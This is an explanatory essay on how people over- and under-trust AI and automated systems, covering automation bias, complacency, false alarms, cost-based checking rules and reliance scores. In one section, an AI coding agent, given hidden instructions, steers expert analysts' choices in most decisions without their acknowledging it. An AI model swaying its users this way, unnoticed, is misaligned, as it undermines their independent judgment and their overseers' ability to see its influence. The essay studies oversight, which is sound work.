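Radiologists have trusted the same AI tool both too little and too much. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) reports that doctors using CheXpert, an AI system for reading scans, often overrode its predictions when it was confident, and often gave up better predictions of their own for the system's when it was uncertain. Telling them to trust the tool more would have reduced the first error but worsened the second. The article attributes the errors to the tool's lack of transparency, which left radiologists unable to tell when to trust it.

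### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two kinds of inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation more than its capabilities warrant, often because people have unknowingly violated an assumption it depends on. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

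Both terms refer to behaviour, so misuse does not require overtrust. The security analyst with 152 unchecked alerts may be misusing the tool while judging its reliability accurately. A second analyst to share the checking would help, but a course on the dangers of AI would not, because the first analyst already knows them.

Automation bias is a more specific failure, in which someone relies on a system's output instead of examining the evidence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it and distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture that the AI did not mark. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it against other information, as when a radiologist reports a shadow as a fracture because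 the AI marked it.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues induced a commission error in a flight simulator experiment published in 1998. A false automated message indicated an engine fire, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. The same pilots said in interviews that they would not shut down an engine based on such a message alone.

Researchers disagree about whether automation bias differs from complacency, which means checking too seldom. Romeo and Conti note that some researchers stress differences in their causes, while others attribute both to the same failures of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably in their review.

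The distinction between complacency and automation bias matters for supervision because complacency concerns how often a person checks, while automation bias concerns what they accept as evidence. An analyst who samples one dismissed alert in a hundred, when the stakes justify one in ten, is complacent however carefully they examine it. An analyst who opens every alert but accepts the tool's "harmless" label as conclusive shows automation bias but not complacency, at least by how often they check. When an analyst misses a real intrusion, the outcome alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

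### When accepting an output beats checking it

Calling someone complacent implies a standard for how much checking is enough. The simplest version compares the expected cost of accepting an output with the cost of checking it. If an output is wrong with probability p, an error that gets through costs L, and a check costs c and catches every error, then accepting is better when

p × L < c.

Accepting a system's output without checking it makes sense when the probability of an error is below c ÷ L. If a check takes three minutes (c) and an error takes 30 minutes to repair (L), the threshold is 10%.

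Poor specificity can cause too much checking or too little, as the agent in the table shows. Its overall error rate is 15%, above the threshold, so a developer who trusts all its work equally will check everything, which takes 3,000 minutes. A developer who knows the two error rates will accept the routine edits, losing 1,200 minutes to 40 errors, and spend 600 minutes checking the database changes, for a total of 1,800. If a check takes six minutes instead, the threshold rises to 20%. The first developer will then accept everything and lose 4,500 minutes to 150 errors, while the second will still check only the database changes, for a total of 2,400 minutes.

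Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches only a share h of errors and wrongly rejects a share f of sound outputs, at a cost of F each, its total expected cost is

c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fF.

Accepting still costs pL. Subtracting the errors that would get through either way shows that checking is worthwhile only when

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

The supervisor described earlier had an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, with a 2% base rate. If a miss loses 200 minutes, a check takes two and a wrong rejection wastes 20, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 2.98, so checking is slightly better than accepting everything. If hurrying lowers the hit rate to 70% without saving any time, the left side falls to 2.8, and the supervisor would do better to accept everything. But accepting everything lets the harmful requests through, so this is as much a reason to improve the checks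 as to reduce them.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, argues that appropriate reliance depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the machine, and that relying on the machine completely may be best when it is much more accurate. The formula explains why, since the person would then catch few errors and reject much sound work.

The supervisor has to estimate p, and trust is in effect that estimate. A misjudgement changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimated error rate and the true one. If a supervisor believes that an agent errs 1% of the time when the true rate is 5%, the mistake causes serious harm with a threshold of 3% but none with a threshold of 10%.

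When errors are serious, the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile can be too low to establish from experience. If an agent's mistake would take 10,000 minutes to repair and a perfect check takes two, the developer should stop checking only when the error rate is below 0.02%. After n outputs without an error, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so reaching that confidence for a rate of 0.02% would take about 15,000 flawless outputs. At 100 outputs a day, that is 150 working days, and the developer would also have to assume that nobody had updated the model or changed its tasks in that time.

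The effort of checking deserves as much scrutiny as the error rate. Romeo and Conti report an earlier review's finding that people are more likely to place undue trust in automation when its work is harder to verify. But by the rule above, people should accept more outputs when checking takes more effort, even if their trust has not changed. Researchers who record only acceptances cannot tell whether people have come to overrate the system or have decided, perhaps correctly, that checking is no longer worth the effort.

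### Scoring right advice and wrong advice separately

Researchers have often measured reliance by counting agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the system's. For numerical estimates, researchers also use "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice. None of these measures shows whether people were right to rely on the system as much as they did.

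To find that out, researchers record a person's first answer, show the AI's advice, and record the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter when the first answer and the advice conflict. If the advice is right, the person can switch to it (correct AI reliance) or keep the wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). If the advice is wrong, the person can keep the right answer (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (over-reliance). Two scores follow:

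relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

These are the share of right advice people follow and the share of wrong advice they reject. Suppose four supervisors each face 100 yes-or-no questions on which their first answer conflicts with the system's. The system is right on 60 and the supervisor on the other 40.

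| Supervisor | Switches | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 88 |
| B | 60 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 52 |
| Always switches | 100 | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60 |
| Never switches | 0 | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 |

A and B have the same switch fraction, but only A can tell good advice from bad. B switches 60% of the time whatever the quality of the advice and gets fewer answers right than someone who always switches. Anyone who switches without regard to quality has two scores that add up to 100%, as B's do, so a total above 100% indicates an ability to tell good advice from bad. A's total is 75 points above that baseline.

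The two scores also show whether a supervisor relies on the system too much or too little. A supervisor who scores 95% on right advice and 20% on wrong advice is overrelying, and one with the scores reversed is underrelying, though both have the same average.

These measures have been easier to apply in laboratories than at work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, and 20 tested novices. A developer deciding on a permission request usually sees the agent's proposal before forming any view, so there is no first answer to compare with the final decision. The scores also don't account for how serious errors are or how long checks take. When a system is 99% accurate, its errors are trivial and checks are slow, a person is right to accept everything, even though they then reject none of the wrong advice.

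### A trial in which no answer was wrong

Every measure so far requires someone to know which advice was right. In much expert work that isn't possible, because the evidence supports more than one reasonable choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an agent may write the code and run the numbers but the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).

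The researchers gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) data about a fictional farming cooperative, whose board wanted to know whether to expand or end a paid advisory service for members. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, reports that the board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board did not define productivity.

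Each analyst worked with Claude Code and had to make four analytical decisions on the way to a recommendation:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between farms that enrolled and farms that didn't, or compare their levels directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
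- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time, but the choice could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

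The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. 新智元 reports rates from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity. Some analysts would have made the same choice without the agent. If the agent's lean determined a share s of the decisions, and half of the rest matched it by chance, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s is 72%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimated an effect of 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 83%.

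According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Having a prior opinion gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where an analyst had already expressed a preference, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed.

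The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The indirect effect may have been much larger. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

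### What miscalibration can mean here

By the standard scores, an analyst who followed the agent every time made no mistakes, because the agent never gave wrong advice. One alternative is to ask how much evidence the agent's preference provided. It provided none, because a coin flip had determined it. The agent's arguments provided some evidence, but it would have argued just as honestly for the other side if the coin had landed differently. An analyst who knew this would have ignored the preference and asked for the case for each side.

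But the analysts did not know this, and in ordinary work an agent's preference may reflect real knowledge of what usually succeeds. The 86% therefore measures the agent's influence, but doesn't by itself show that the analysts were foolish to listen.

Reliance can also be judged against the person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers built three AI advisors from each participant's value profile. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. By this standard, an analyst relies too much when they adopt a choice their own priorities would have led them to reject. The standard is hard to apply to the trial because an analyst may have no settled view on how to weight farms until someone raises the question, and the agent usually raised it first.

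The most useful standard may be whether analysts were too sure of the conclusion. An analyst can reasonably choose yield per hectare, but shouldn't be highly confident in a recommendation that the other measure would have reversed. Anyone can test for this by rerunning the analysis with the alternative options, which gives something like a right answer to judge confidence against. 新智元 reports that analysts in the trial rated their confidence from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on the result). The averages give some reason for concern: 71 for analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions, and 73 for those who had departed from it at least once.

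When a questionnaire asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it first appears, because the questions asked for reasons, and a person who finds an argument convincing can give it as a reason without saying where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along with the agent.

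In either case, an overseer could not have told from the explanations how much the agent had contributed. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same has been true of other advice. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The listed price swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted its influence, while the estate agents largely denied it.

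A trust questionnaire would not have identified the analysts most at risk either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the agent's influence was not reliably reduced by research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. However, the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### The trial's limits, and whether the agent helped

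KIberblick acknowledges several limits. The researchers used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

The study's most important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An agent without such instructions might present both options more evenly, and people might then follow it less. But it would still have preferences, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no lean. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, because a shared preference would look like independent agreement.

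An agent's choices can also depend on how the problem is described. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents analysed whether an exposure causes disease. The result matched the agent's prior expectations under one framing but not under the other. With the model GLM-5.2, the difference in conclusions between the framings was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when the prompt specified the total causal effect as the goal, and to 54 when the prompt also identified which measurements came after the exposure. Users who know what they want to measure can therefore reduce the agent's discretion, but many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had not yet decided what to measure.

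The analysts would not necessarily have done better alone. Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without the agent. Six of those 11 made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it, according to 新智元. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in errors, because if the nine flawed analyses had been spread at random among all 61 people, six or more would have fallen to the 11 less than once in a thousand times.

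Self-selection is a more likely one. The 11 chose their own group, and people who decline to use an agent may differ in skill, habits or motivation from those who accept. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented errors but cannot show how many. A benefit is plausible, since current agents are good at writing correct statistical code.

If the benefit is real, the analysts had good reason to trust the agent's code and much less reason to adopt its views on which farms should count. A single rating of trust in the agent would not capture this difference between functions, known as functional specificity. The trial does not show that confidence in the code caused the deference, because the researchers did not vary the quality of the code.

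They also did not vary cognitive load, so the trial cannot show whether busier analysts would have deferred more. Haste does not seem to explain every case. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent then argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

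## How overload pushes trust too high or too low

Overload can push a supervisor's trust too high or too low, depending largely on which of the system's errors the supervisor sees. An agent's subtle bugs go unnoticed until someone looks for them, and busy people look less often. False alarms interrupt people whether or not they are looking, and do the most harm when people have little time.

### How unseen errors raise trust

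Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day, 5% of them wrong, and a developer checks them all. Then a second project arrives with a deadline. The new project will visibly fail without the developer, while the agent seems to be doing fine, so the developer now checks only 10 of its changes a day.

If those 10 checks are perfect, the chance of finding no error that day is 0.95^10, or 60%, compared with 8% for 50 checks. Hurried checks also miss errors. If they catch only half, the chance of finding none rises to 0.975^10, or 78%.

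A small sample does not by itself make people too trusting. Of many developers in this position, 60% would see no errors and think better of the agent, but the other 40% would see at least one error in ten and might think worse of it than it deserves. If their checks were perfect, their average observed error rate would still be 5%.

Imperfect checks make the agent seem more reliable than it is. If the true error rate is 5%, developers who catch half the errors observe an average rate of 2.5%. People may also count unchecked work as good work. Suppose a developer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 5%. Ten clean checks should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 60%. But a developer who checked only ten of the day's 50 changes, and remembers all 50 as trouble-free evidence, would raise it to 89%.

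Trust also affects how much people check next time. A developer who has found an error may check 20 changes the next day and get a better estimate of the error rate. One who has found none may check only five, with a 77% chance of finding nothing again. Distrust therefore tends to correct itself when it leads to more checking, but overtrust reduces the checking that would correct it.

There is some evidence that trust grows with use. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared faces with the help of a facial recognition system. Almost half of those who did not trust the system at first believed afterwards that it had helped them. They may well have been right, since good systems are far more accurate than the average person at this task. Rising trust is a problem only when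 people trust the system more than its reliability justifies.

### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, supervisors can become complacent without believing that the automation is infallible, just by giving their limited attention to the manual tasks. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

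The review extends this explanation to automation bias. A person who accepts wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in. A record of which screens someone opened therefore cannot prove that they checked the advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model also includes feedback from experience. People become readier to leave the automation alone as long as nothing visibly goes wrong, and an obvious failure makes them check again. A reliable system seldom fails obviously, so most of the time its users are becoming less inclined to check it.

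Much of this account rests on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They tested 40 people in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, in four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the fuel supply, while an automated aid monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the aid missed.

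For some people the aid's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions detected. For others it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating aid caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% among people with a constant one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions the aid missed, and changes in its reliability had no effect.

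The single-task result shows that people could recognise a malfunction when they had nothing else to do. Malfunctions in this simulation occurred more than once a minute, so the result does not conflict with vigilance research, in which people get worse at watching for rare signals even without a second task.

The poor detection seems to have been partly due to the aid's reliability staying constant. High reliability alone cannot explain it, because some people in the constant condition had an aid that missed 44% of malfunctions. A plausible explanation is that the alternating aid kept giving people new reasons to check, while the constant one let them settle into a routine of looking elsewhere.

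The aid in this experiment also failed much more often than most systems used at work, which probably made the task easier because each failure reminded people that the aid was imperfect. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reviews research on imperfect alarms and reports that complacency does the most harm the first time an alarm system misses something. At that point the person has never seen the system fail and may have stopped looking at the underlying data altogether.

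### When sparse checking is the right choice

In 2000 the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that experiments of this kind do not prove complacency. A reliable system should be checked only occasionally, they said, and even someone who checks it as often as they should will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people check less often than is optimal.

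The earlier example of a developer with two agents shows why this objection is serious. If the unattended agent went wrong once in 1,000 minutes, the best interval between looks was ten minutes. If it went wrong once in 100,000 minutes, with everything else unchanged, the best interval would be 100 minutes. If the sign of a fault stayed on the screen for only ten minutes, an ideal supervisor who looked every 100 minutes would miss 90% of the signs. An experimenter who counted only the misses would call that supervisor complacent.

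In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how often participants in this kind of flight simulation should look at each task. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, then compared what people had done in earlier experiments with the strategy that had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same whatever the aid's reliability. People with a constant, highly reliable aid incurred a higher penalty than necessary, which suggests that their poor detection was not simply a result of sensibly prioritising other tasks.

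But Bagheri and Jamieson also found that these participants monitored more efficiently over time. If growing trust had caused the poor monitoring, efficiency should have fallen, so the researchers concluded that the pattern was inconsistent with complacency. The participants may instead have been learning how to divide their attention among several unfamiliar tasks.

The original experiment also gives a reason to doubt Moray and Inagaki's argument. An aid that constantly missed 44% of malfunctions left more for people to catch than one that missed 44% only half the time. If people sampled the gauges optimally, those with the worse aid should have looked at least as often as those with the alternating aid. Yet people with constant aids did much worse overall, which is hard to explain as a rational response to reliability.

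Moray and Inagaki were right that a missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. Their objection matters more for today's AI agents than for the 1993 aid because many agents fail far less often. Whether a developer who glances at an agent twice a day is complacent depends on how often the agent fails and how much harm a failure would do. The experiments show that competing tasks can make people miss failures they would otherwise easily catch, but they are less convincing on how much of this comes from misplaced trust.

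### How false alarms lower trust

False alarms push trust the other way, and they are hard to avoid when a detector watches for something rare. Suppose that one event in 1,000 is a real problem. The detector catches 95% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless event | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
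| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are real, or about 2%. Catching every problem would barely raise that share, since 100 real alerts out of 5,095 is still about 2%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of harmless events would raise it to about 9%. For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to occur on fewer than one harmless event in 1,000.

Designers often make the problem worse by trying not to miss real dangers. Colcombe gives the example of a cockpit display that warns pilots of possible collisions. A collision course is rare, but missing one could be fatal, so designers set the display to warn on slight evidence. The display must also predict far enough ahead for the pilot to act, and either aircraft may turn before the predicted collision. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, identified false alarms as a common cause of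 disuse and blamed designers for often ignoring the base rate when they choose the warning threshold.

A person who keeps answering false alarms learns that alarms are usually false and starts to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Alert fatigue is the broader decline in people's response after they see too many alerts. Cognitive load strengthens both because each alert takes time from another task. Checking all 5,090 alerts at two minutes each would take about 170 hours and uncover 95 real problems.

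People usually still answer some alarms. In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were real, so they responded about 75% of the time to an alarm that was right 75% of the time. An analyst who did the same with the detector above, choosing alerts at random, would open 2% of them and find about two of the 95 real problems. Real analysts should do better because they have other information, such as the type of alert.

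An analyst who ignores most alerts may still trust the detector the right amount. An analyst who believes that about 2% of alerts are real has judged this detector correctly. Whether to open an alert also depends on how much harm a missed problem would do. Under the earlier accept-or-check rule, a two-minute check that catches every real problem is worthwhile if missing one would do harm equivalent to losing more than about 107 minutes. A network intrusion would usually do much more harm than that, so the analyst may be trusting the alerts correctly and still checking too few.

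The analyst's trust becomes miscalibrated when it is the same for all alerts. Suppose 100 of the 5,090 alerts come from a rule that is right 70% of the time. Those 100 alerts identify 70 of the 95 real problems, while the other 4,990 identify only 25. An analyst who has learned that "alerts are nearly always false" will trust that rule too little.

### Trusting silence and distrusting alarms

The same detector can cause both overtrust and undertrust in one person. Colcombe distinguishes reliance, which is letting a system watch for problems while it is silent, from compliance, which is responding quickly when it sounds an alarm. A system that seldom misses problems encourages reliance, and one that seldom raises false alarms encourages compliance. A detector with a low threshold has few misses but many false alarms, so people tend to trust its silence and distrust its alerts.

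For the detector above, both attitudes have a basis in fact. When it raises no alert, the chance of a real problem is only 5 in 94,910. But an analyst who stops checking the underlying data will miss those five, and one who also dismisses the alerts will miss most of the other 95, even though the detector flagged them.

False alarms also impair the other work of people who respond to them conscientiously. In four experiments, Colcombe had people respond to a collision-warning display while they did either a tracking task or a working memory task. People made larger tracking errors and remembered less accurately when the display gave more false alarms. A three-stage alert that indicated how likely a conflict was did not reduce these effects. Alerts that used speech or other sounds tended to pull attention quickly to the display at the expense of the other task.

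When a detector misses more problems, supervisors stop assuming that no alarm means no problem and spend more time examining the raw data. This makes them more likely to catch what the detector misses, but leaves them less attention for their other work. Adjusting the detector's threshold therefore affects that other work as well as the detector's own errors.

### Alarms in hospitals and security teams

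Some of the best field evidence comes from a 2015 study in which Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in the United States. Over 210 hours, they recorded 5,070 alarms from patient monitors. They judged that 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care, and 99% of those on a general ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

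The cry-wolf effect predicts this, but the researchers observed the nurses without controlling how many alarms they heard. If a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms for a child the nurse has just examined, the nurse has good reason to respond more slowly. A shift with many alarms may also be a busy one, which would also slow responses. The study is better evidence that false alarms are linked to slower responses than that distrust is the cause.

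Other hospital studies suggest that the volume is not unusual. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and in which intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have a similar problem. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for the 2022 study *99% False Positives*. They found that many of the alerts people called false alarms were accurate but had an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report that someone copied thousands of files at midnight when the copying was a scheduled backup. A more accurate tool would still raise these alerts unless it also learned what was normal for that organisation.

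Interviews are good for explaining why analysts ignore alerts but cannot establish how often they ignore alerts about real attacks. The earlier figure of 4,484 alerts a day is even weaker evidence. It comes from respondents' own estimates in a survey by Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software and has a commercial interest in portraying existing tools as inadequate.

Conklin and colleagues describe how alerts of very different value can end up in the same list. In their example, a submarine technician monitors a network of nearly 1,000 devices. Signs of a hidden intruder appear alongside notices about old printer software and low disk space. Some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never clear because they result from how the system was installed. The technician learns to ignore the display, which is sensible for most of the alerts but could mean missing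 the intruder.

### AI advice under time pressure

If overload increases reliance on AI, people should follow its advice more closely when they have less time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

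The researchers counted an expert's judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test. They looked for cases in which an expert was right before seeing the AI's estimate, then wrong after seeing an incorrect one. They also calculated the weight of advice, which here ran from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it fully).

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
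|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average weight given to AI advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Time pressure slightly increased reliance on the AI, raising the weight experts gave its advice from 0.48 to 0.54. If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 60%, this would move the final answer from about 39% to about 42%. Time pressure did not change how many correct answers experts abandoned after wrong advice.

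Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these errors more severe but not more frequent. That is possible, but the difference between 19.4 and 27.8 points is based on 19 cases in each condition, and errors varied so widely that it could easily be due to chance. The AI reduced the experts' average error both with and without the time limit, so the extra reliance did not cancel its overall benefit.

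The 7% figure understates how often experts abandoned a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, because it is a share of all 280 answers in each condition, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But no group estimated the images twice without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changed answers.

Experience offered some protection, as experts with more years in the field gave the AI's estimates less weight. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided answers also gave the estimates less weight, but experts who were more confident while using the AI gave them more. The experts' average confidence also rose with AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. They may have felt surer because its estimates agreed with theirs, or may have followed it more closely when they felt sure, but the data don't show which.

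### Evidence that does not fit a simple rule

Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 129 non-experts. They saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The system's advice improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces only briefly.

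People relied on the system more under time pressure, but they did not accept significantly more of its errors. The system made only two errors in each time condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase. An earlier version with an easier set of faces produced no significant effects, although the results pointed in the same direction. The researchers think people did too well on their own in that version to need much help.

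Relying more on the system under time pressure was probably sensible in this experiment. Someone who has seen two faces for two seconds has less evidence than someone who has seen them for ten, but the system is equally accurate in both cases. A person who knows this should give the system's answer more weight when time is short. The increased reliance therefore does not show that trust has become excessive.

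Time pressure can correct undertrust. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Stephen Rice and Keller in which people worked with a highly reliable aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. In a simulated search for targets from a drone, people also depended more on an aid when hurried, which improved their results if the aid was reliable and worsened them if it was not.

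Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. In two experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, and some had an aid, which was either reliable or unreliable. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when people saw its advice after making their own assessment.

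Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. Romeo and Conti cite a review's conclusion that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it is linked more closely to cognitive load than to multitasking. A single hard case may therefore cause as much automation bias as several easy ones.

The experiments with AI advice also leave out much of what overloads people at work. They used short deadlines, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually hurried because they have too many cases. A pathologist with a long queue can spend five minutes on a difficult image and less on the others. A ten-second countdown removes that choice, so an experiment that uses one measures how people use advice in a hurry but not how they divide their time among cases.

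### How tunnelling and trust reinforce each other

Trust affects where people look. In the SEEV model, people look less often where they expect little new information, and supervisors who trust a system expect little new information from it. Where supervisors look determines which errors they see, and so whether they have reason to change how much they trust the system.

People who trust an agent too much can correct their trust if they let it guide their attention and take account of what they see. Suppose again that an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 minutes, that the ideal interval between looks is ten minutes, and that the sign of each fault stays on the screen for ten minutes. By the earlier formula, a developer who thinks faults are nine times rarer than they are would look every 30 minutes and catch a third of the signs. That is still three times as many faults as they believed the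 agent made, so they should trust the agent less and look more often.

Attentional tunnelling blocks this correction, because the developer's estimate no longer affects when they look. If a difficult bug elsewhere keeps them away from the agent for an hour at a time, they will see only one sign in six. If they don't allow for the signs they missed, they will conclude that the agent fails a sixth as often as it does.

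This belief can persist after the difficult bug is fixed. The mistaken estimate would justify looking at the agent about every 24 minutes instead of every ten. At that rate, the developer would see one sign of a fault about every 41 hours, roughly a working week, and would need many weeks to learn how often the agent really fails. A fault that leaves no visible sign would not correct the estimate at all.

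Distrust can also persist because people stop checking. An analyst who ignores the detector described earlier never finds out which of its alerts were real. Even if they tested it by opening ten alerts at random, there would be an 83% chance that all ten were false, which would reinforce their belief that the alerts were worthless.

The experiments support parts of this account, but none tracked where people looked, how much they trusted the system and which errors they missed over weeks of work. It is therefore unclear how strongly tunnelling and trust reinforce each other in practice.

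The process can also start with a visible failure that makes someone trust an agent too little. After one agent deletes a file, for example, a developer may reread every change it makes while three other agents work unattended. The developer spends too long on the agent that failed, and the other three appear reliable because nobody is checking them.

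## Why a supervised AI can fail where neither partner would alone

A supervisor who tunnels or trusts too much can miss an AI system's errors. The supervisor's presence can also make the people who build and run the system less careful, because they expect someone to catch its mistakes. Together, these effects support an argument that pairing a person with an AI can be less safe than using either alone:

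1. A person who does a job alone looks at the evidence, because there is no machine's answer to accept.
2. An organisation that knowingly runs an AI system without a supervisor adds other safeguards, such as automatic limits on what the system can do.
3. When an organisation pairs the two, the person looks at less of the evidence and the organisation leaves out some of the other safeguards.

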